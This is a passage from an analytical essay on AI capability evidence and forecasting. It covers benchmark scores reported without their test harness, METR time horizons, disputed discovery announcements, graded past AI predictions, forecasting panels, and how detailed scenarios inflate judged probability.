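The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 provided a clearer example of a score being reported without its test conditions. ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, and published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two runs used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model can remember and which tools it can use.

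In ARC Prize's Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

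Both scores are legitimate. Any developer can use the adapter's features, so 99.9% describes a system that people can build, but the Standard harness is the one to use for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored in the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

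OpenAI had good reason to know how much the harness mattered, because five weeks earlier its own *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its results. ARC Prize also added to the excitement. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He was referring to the number of actions Astra needed. With the adapter, it used fewer than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Accurate coverage was possible on the day, as Buntz (2026) showed by giving both results in the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

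Even the smaller figure was an enormous gain over the 0.43% and 0.18% that an earlier ARC Prize analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reported for the two models in its title. But TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's broad Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced. That was five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, though Artificial Analysis soon replaced the index with version 4.2, which has harder tasks. That week, someone could have cited an accurate number to call Astra either a breakthrough or a disappointment.

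### A mathematics test that ran out of problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. The problems are difficult even for specialists, but a computer can check the answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

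The two percentages come from slightly different tests, because Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections cannot account for the gain. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and the early models had been right on every faulty problem, their score would still have been below 50%.

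This is very clear evidence of rapid progress. It also shows how quickly a measurement can stop being useful, because any later model better than Astra will get the same result.

### Work outside the benchmarks

Much ordinary work lacks the clear goals and program-checkable answers of benchmark tasks, and until recently there was little data on how well AI does it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete its real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

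In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this kind of data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% success horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes in OpenAI and 9 minutes in Google, compared with the 4 hours that METR's chart gave Mythos. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, went well beyond what METR measured, using Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

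Some of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's testers are new to each problem, as a freelancer would be, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the project and needs less time for the same job. Naam puts this difference at up to a factor of ten, which is too small to explain the whole gap he finds.

METR's formula suggests how the optimists and Naam can both be reading the data correctly. Its curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two groups by treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. In March, the 50% horizon is then about 51 minutes and the 80% horizon 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon is 133 minutes, a doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon is only 16 minutes. Agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. These figures are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the data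 from a curve through two points, and the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck because he adjusts for faulty tools and impossible requests. Still, they show why the choice of success rate could make a large difference to the trend at work, even though it makes little difference on METR's tasks.

Speeding up one part of a job may also add little finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose study MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The gap between coding and releases could arise because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. If it were a third of that work and became 2.8 times as fast while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by about 27%.

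Research has similar bottlenecks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that the agents were weak at judging what makes a good study. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test with a clearer goal. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%.

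The strongest evidence on the other side comes from inside Anthropic. The company had earlier found no sustained doubling of its research pace. METR then spent 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as a year before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without it. The two figures are compatible, since speeding up a little over half the work twelvefold would double the overall pace.

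The 1.9 figure measures growth in benchmark scores, so it is subject to the same doubts about how well benchmarks represent other work. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain much of it, but other inputs,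 such as staff, still could.

The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to take the finding seriously despite the redactions. He goes much further than METR, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next, perhaps less than a year away. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but added that it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Extrapolating without that caution assumes that the trend measured over the past year will continue.

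### Two discoveries, announced and disputed

Scientific discoveries should be good evidence of general ability, since nobody can look up an answer that does not yet exist. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and had made progress on eleven others. Weil deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website catalogues the problems, called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". An "open" problem on Bloom's site was only one for which he did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

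Finding forgotten solutions in a vast literature is useful to mathematicians, and OpenAI could have announced that accurately. Instead, its announcement used "open" in a much grander sense than the narrow one on Bloom's site, the kind of shift in meaning that LaCroix and colleagues describe. Bloom could correct the announcement quickly because the list was his and the papers were public.

By July 2026, OpenAI was crediting Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in the mathematics of networks that had been open for decades. That claim depends on whether the proof is correct, and a reader who had concluded from the Erdős mistake that language models can only retrieve old mathematics would have been poorly prepared to judge it.

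The second case is harder to settle. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then published *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in which a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The enzyme system may be as new and interesting as Anthropic says, but the dispute is over how much of the discovery was Claude's. "Helped discover" could mean anything from supplying the central idea to summarizing other people's results.

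A record of what the researchers gave Claude and what it produced would help a lot to settle this. Without one, the announcement is weak evidence that AI can do science, because a company could truthfully have made it in either case.

### What the results leave open about AGI

The companies' claims of fast improvement are well supported. Scores rose on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, and the success rate on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour tasks doubled. These gains count against the claim that AI progress has stalled. The companies' claims about AGI need more evidence, because on most definitions AGI has to do well at work that these tests leave out.

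METR does not think a single time horizon can describe a model's ability across the economy. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation, so the shortest of those horizons matters most for meeting it, but METR's chart is about software.

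The tests probably also make AI look more capable than it is. Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. This is usually possible in coding and mathematics, and on most benchmarks. Rapid gains on such tasks are therefore likely whether AGI is close or far away, so each further gain is only modest evidence that it is close.

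METR has begun to test models on tasks that call for judgement. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes some of these along with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some capabilities. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rapid improvement on tasks like these would be much stronger evidence for AGI than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks.

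## How have earlier predictions about AI turned out?

Test scores cannot show how far today's models are from AGI or how long it will take to get there, so every predicted date depends partly on someone's judgement. People have made such predictions since the 1950s, and enough deadlines have passed to check some of them. Enthusiasts promised machines that arrived decades late or still don't exist. Sceptics said language models would not learn to do certain things, which the models often did within a year or two.

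### Machines that came late or not at all

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, includes the best-known failures. Among them are predictions by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics; I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker who originated the idea that intelligent machines could set off an "intelligence explosion"; Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT; and Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work behind modern neural networks.

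| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | No machine could |
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Nobody built one |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | Programs were still narrow |
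| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 | Nobody built one |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" within five years | 2021 | Radiologists are still in demand |

Simon's prediction is the clearest failure because he gave a date, covered every kind of work and expressed no doubt. Good was more careful. His "more probable than not" could mean a probability of only 51%, and one failed prediction is weak evidence against a forecaster who claimed no more than that. Minsky's "substantially" and "within a generation" are vague, but by 1997 AI had not met any reasonable interpretation of them.

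The 1970 quotation comes from an article by the journalist Brad Darrach in Life magazine. Minsky later said he had been misquoted, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed, though it does show what a popular magazine would print about AI at the time.

Hinton's prediction is harder to grade than its reputation suggests. The Archive counts it as false because the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown. Given that growth, his advice that "people should stop training radiologists now" was bad, but the number of radiologists doesn't show whether software reads scans better than they do. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of images. In the original talk he also said that it might take ten years, which the Archive leaves out, although he called the five-year forecast "completely obvious".

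A prediction can be right about what is possible but wrong about when it will happen. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. The prediction would have badly misled anyone who planned around 1968, but it would also have been a mistake to conclude that year that computers would never do it.

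### What a list of failures leaves out

Visitors to the Archive can filter its entries by "falsified" or "open". It has no category for predictions that came true, so it can't show how often predictions about AI are wrong.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 70% chance, and 14 of them happen. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the events happened as often as predicted. But a list of only the failures would include the other six events and make the forecaster look incompetent.

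Journalists and historians also tend to quote bold predictions, such as the promise of a thinking machine in eight years, and forget the colleagues who doubted them. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, and his results suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The typical researcher of the period seems to have been far more cautious than Simon or Minsky.

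### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied predictions gathered through a systematic literature search rather than a list of famous mistakes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

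Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the author gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if the author gave one, and the median for a group of experts. This made the predictions comparable, but it discarded each author's uncertainty and required judgement calls, such as deciding what "during this century" meant.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The data better fit a second theory, that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as coming from experts, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions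 that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. Their finding became widely known, but it came from a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala appear to have used recorded how each author had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. An expert who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and the same person could appear in both groups, as Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil did. Both Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

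Armstrong then divided the predictions by the author's actual occupation. The share predicting that AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers, and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but they no longer look alike. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, which fits the suspicion that optimists choose to work on AGI.

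So the claim about experts no longer holds up, but predictions do cluster around twenty years, though less strongly than claimed. Over a third of all the predictions fell between 10 and 25 years ahead. That distance is convenient for the people making predictions, because it makes their work seem relevant and they won't be proved wrong until late in their careers. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that old and recent predictions have fairly similar distributions, apart from the very oldest. If people kept saying "twenty years" as the research changed, the research can't have influenced their predictions much.

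However, past failures don't show that the latest prediction will fail. A 2012 prediction that AI was twenty years away could still come true by 2032, even though the same prediction made in 1970 was wrong. The dataset also isn't weighted by how many people shared a view. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted Michie's whole survey as one prediction, the same as a guess by a single novelist or engineer.

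Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for why experts should struggle does not depend on the faulty column. People develop reliable judgement when they face similar problems repeatedly and learn quickly whether they were right. Someone predicting the first human-level machine gets no such practice. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs only money and hard work from progress that needs a new idea. Project managers can estimate the first kind fairly well, but nobody can say when a new idea will come. Predictions based on faster computers often assumed, without argument, that no new idea was needed.

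*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up study of individual predictions, found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than their unaided judgement. Forecasters get more feedback now, because companies release new AI models every few months and testers publish the scores. That should help forecasters predict next year's scores, but it gives them no practice at predicting AGI.

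### Grading two company predictions

In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The 90% claim is more specific than most company leaders' predictions because it has a number and a deadline, September 2025 at the latest. But Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

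Most listeners would have taken him to mean the whole software industry, and on that reading he was wrong. In April 2025 the heads of Google and Microsoft put AI's share of their companies' new code at around 30%, and nothing suggests that the industry tripled that figure by September. In October Amodei made the much narrower claim that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it works with.

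Even the narrow version of the prediction can't be graded without an agreed way to count code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that in May 2026, eight months after the deadline, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, meaning accepted into its products and systems. "Over 80%" may or may not mean 90%, and Amodei may have been counting all the code that Claude wrote, including code that engineers later discarded.

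Amodei was right about the direction of change. Before February 2025, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits. A sceptic who had predicted in March 2025 that the share would stay below 20% for years would have been further off than Amodei, at least about Anthropic. Both predictions were about the share of code written by AI, not the amount of useful software produced, which the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang suggests grows far more slowly than the volume of code.

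In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and he admitted that it might fail completely. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

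The announcement came on time, but OpenAI made the prediction, wrote the definition, collected the data and judged the result. Altman had not named a test in advance. OpenAI's later figures show that its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October. This leaves room for doubt about the announcement, since tasks of a few days are longer still. It does not refute the announcement, because a system working "under human direction" is allowed some help. A fair grade would be "met, according to OpenAI".

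In October 2025, OpenAI could easily have made the prediction checkable by publishing sample tasks, a minimum success rate and the name of an outside examiner. It still has time to do this for its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What sceptics thought language models could not do

Language models had doubters before they were famous. In *What on earth is going on with AI?*, an essay from the research and teaching group fast.ai, a developer recalls asking friends who studied language processing whether a model trained on general text could apply what it learned to other language tasks. They all said no, because language was too complex. This method later became the basis of ChatGPT and its rivals. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, there was "remarkably little interest from researchers", Gwern (2020) wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the idea that larger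 models trained on more data would keep getting more capable.

On a podcast in January 2022, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He argued that no text explains this because everyone knows it. GPT-4 could answer such questions by March 2023.

In the summer of 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued with several sceptics, including Marcus and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, over whether GPT-3's mistakes revealed a limit of the method or only of that version of the model. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Aaronson writes that the sceptics were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

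The argument resumed in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on the dangers of AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He also wrote that bets should be about verifiable predictions. In his reply, Alexander went through Pinker's predictions about language models, starting with doubts from 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

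Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two on a table. In the 2022 argument, Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, while Pinker, by Alexander's account, guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. This was a fair test because Alexander and Pinker had expected different results before anyone knew the answer.

Alexander also quotes Pinker as saying in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The full sentence, in Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), continues, "but it will improve". The omitted words contradict, at least for 2023, Alexander's accusation that Pinker seemed to think, at every stage, that AI would get no more intelligent than it already was.

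The predictions he did make have a mixed record. He named no measure of improvement, but the best-known one, METR's time horizon, has grown exponentially since then. He also expected models to make fewer absurd mistakes but never stop making them altogether, which has held up well. He thought we would probably always have machines that "exceed humans in some challenges and not in others". This was still true in late 2026, which Alexander accepts, though Alexander expects continued progress to change it.

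Pinker's explanation of one ChatGPT failure held up worse than his forecasts. He asked ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., and it answered that nobody had specified this. Pinker thought the model had never come across a text stating that people live for continuous stretches of time. If that were the problem, models trained mainly on text should have kept failing, but later ones handle such questions easily. LeCun made the same kind of mistake. Both men concluded that because nobody writes something down, a model could not infer it.

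Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese report on the exchange. Neither admission commits him to Alexander's view that AI has about a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Alexander's success in predicting what GPT-4 could do is not evidence for that number, though it does support the narrower claim that predicting the next model will fall short has been a mistake.

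Alexander attributes the gains to larger models and more training data. But companies have also added reinforcement learning and tools, so it is uncertain whether size alone would have produced the latest models' abilities. People who said in 2022 that language models needed new methods could still claim to be partly right, unlike those who said the models would not learn to add.

Alexander's list is also a selection of failures, this time chosen by an opponent of the sceptics, and the fast.ai essay is one person's memory of being right when his friends were wrong. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, has since criticised Alexander in the same way. His example is AI 2027, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, one version of which ends in human extinction. Pinker points out that it gave 2027 as its authors' most likely year, which was only six weeks away when he wrote. But he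 made the prediction look easier to refute than it was, as Alexander had done with his. The passage Pinker quotes dates the extinction to mid-2030, and he acknowledges that the authors' median dates were later than 2027.

### What forecasting panels got wrong

A forecasting panel avoids some of these problems. Its organisers choose the questions and write the resolution criteria in advance, and they keep every answer, including those too dull to quote. Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities can then turn the answers into a record of how accurate the forecasters were.

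The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then worked in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the institute offered rewards for both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

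The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the superforecasters' median estimates as a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 2.1% chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 12%. Months of paid argument hardly narrowed the gap, which suggests that the disagreement did not come from a few facts that one side had overlooked.

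The tournament's forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, but it also included questions with early deadlines. In 2025 the institute checked the AI questions among these and found that superforecasters and experts had both expected much slower progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected AI to do this in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

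Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress in 2022 would have got all four questions wrong, so these are not four independent mistakes. They also don't show whose estimate of extinction risk is better. The experts did better on AI benchmarks, but neither group was clearly more accurate across all the early questions. Participants with good short-term records did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

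The institute's current expert panel, which it began surveying in 2025, seems to have the same weakness. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These experts had seen ChatGPT and what followed, so surprise at a new technology can't fully explain their underestimates. They may be discounting benchmark trends because such trends have often slowed before, or they may expect further gains to become harder as scores approach the maximum.

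Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, expect AGI much earlier than the institute's panel does. The Metaculus figures below are from July 2026 and come from roughly 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
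| Metaculus | One system passes a text-based Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |

The institute's dates make AGI look closer than its experts think it is, because they exclude the possibility that AGI won't arrive by 2100. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then, and half of that 80% falls before 2050, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The same expert's estimate would therefore pass 50% only after 2050.

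Different definitions explain some of the gap with Metaculus. A system could pass all the tests in Metaculus's harder question but fail the institute's definition because it was a poor accountant. Metaculus also requires skill with physical objects, which the institute does not, so its question is stricter in that respect. The forecasters differ too. The institute recruits its panel, while Metaculus users choose to take part and may be unusually interested in AI.

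The philosopher Carissa Véliz is gloomier about such disagreements. The Irish Times quotes her as writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". One of her examples is a group of nine forecasters who in 2023 put the chance of AI killing most of humanity at 30.5%, compared with the tournament's 0.38%. Some of the gap arises because the nine were looking ahead to 2200 and their question did not require extinction. But the groups also disagree, and at least one of them must be far off. Still, AI Impacts points out that widely scattered predictions show only that many individuals are wrong, not that the whole distribution is uninformative.

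The panels have underestimated AI before, which is a reason to expect high benchmark scores sooner than they forecast. How much earlier than their date of 2050 to expect AGI depends on how quickly high scores turn into reliable work, which the benchmark questions did not cover.

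## What does imagining a detailed future do to our sense of how likely it is?

To judge how likely AGI is to arrive in 2032 or 2050, people have to imagine the years leading up to those dates. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1970s. In several experiments, people who pictured an event came to think it more likely, although they had learned nothing new.

### Why detail convinces

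The best-known experiment concerns a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller.

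They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding a condition can remove cases but never add any, so for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Judging a combination more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman think people answer an easier question, how well each description fits Linda, and treat the answer as a probability. A feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda than a bank teller does.

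The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57% still rated the combination as more likely. When students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the combination. Training helped more, with 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses making the mistake.

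Asking for counts instead of percentages also reduced the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave the combination the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. Gigerenzer (1991), a critic of this whole line of research, argued that such illusions largely disappear when people think in frequencies. The two sides were still arguing in 1996, as Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Whoever was right about human rationality, an easy way to check a story about one imagined future is to ask how many of 100 such futures would contain the same event.

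### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur that year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the estimate for the more detailed event was over three times as high.

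Each forecaster saw only one of the statements, so the group asked about the suspension had no reason to think that it excluded an invasion, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman got a similar result from 245 students. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned over 1,000 people, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

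In both cases, the extra detail supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that the much higher figure they arrive at raises their estimate of both happening. Suppose an analyst gives an invasion a 2% chance and thinks a suspension would follow 25% of the time. The chance of both is 0.5%, but picturing the crisis produces the 25% figure.

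Another of their tests supports this explanation. When they asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a different, unrelated man. The question was just as long, but the age no longer helped explain the heart attack.

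The Istanbul result does not show which group was further from the truth. Mentioning the invasion may have made the second group's estimate too high, or the first group may have forgotten about Poland and guessed too low. If they had forgotten, the longer statement reminded people of a real way the outcome could happen, which is a legitimate use of a scenario. Either way, the forecasters' answers depended on how much of the story they were given.

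Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, applies the finding to predictions about technology. Extra details can make a prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable, so he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. His question applies equally to detailed predictions that AI will cure diseases and to detailed predictions that it will kill everyone.

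Detail can still make a forecast more useful. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% may be more valuable than one between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. A precise prediction gives people more information and is easier to refute, but it is a mistake to become more confident in it because it is precise.

### Multiplying the steps

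A story about how AGI arrives is usually a chain of events, such as continued investment, a technical advance, and AI systems that speed up research. The whole story comes true only if every step does. For a story with eight steps, the probability is

P(story) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈,

where each p is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If every step has a 90% chance, the story has a chance of 0.9⁸, or 43%. Someone could read it, find each step convincing, and not notice that the story is more likely to go wrong somewhere than to come true as written.

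This calculation can go wrong because people often estimate each step on its own instead of assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If eight steps each have a 90% chance on their own, the chance that all of them happen could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Out of 100 possible futures, each step would fail in 10. If no two steps fail in the same future, 80 futures contain a failure and the story comes true in the other 20. If all the steps fail in the same 10 futures, it comes true in the other 90.

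Yudkowsky later raised a serious objection to estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. A critic can make almost any future look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest chance. Eight steps at 60% each give only 1.7%, but that figure is low mainly because the critic has failed to imagine what the world would be like halfway through. If the early steps have already happened, the technology is probably working and money is probably available, so the later steps should be more likely than they look today. If the chances instead rise from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, and then stay at 95% for the last three steps, the result is 23%.

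### Imagining on request

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) changed only what people imagined, whereas the conjunction experiments had changed the description of an event. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Carter's victory seemed more likely to those who had imagined it than to those who had imagined Ford winning.

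The students already knew that either man could win, and the psychologist's instruction contained no information about the voters. Its likelihood ratio was 1, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Once students had pictured a victory, they could picture it again more easily. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, Carroll drew on the psychologist Neisser's proposal that imagining an object and seeing it involve similar mental processes.

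In Carroll's study, imagining a result was enough to make it seem more likely to students. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event had this effect because people invented causes for it, so Carroll asked some students to explain the result as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

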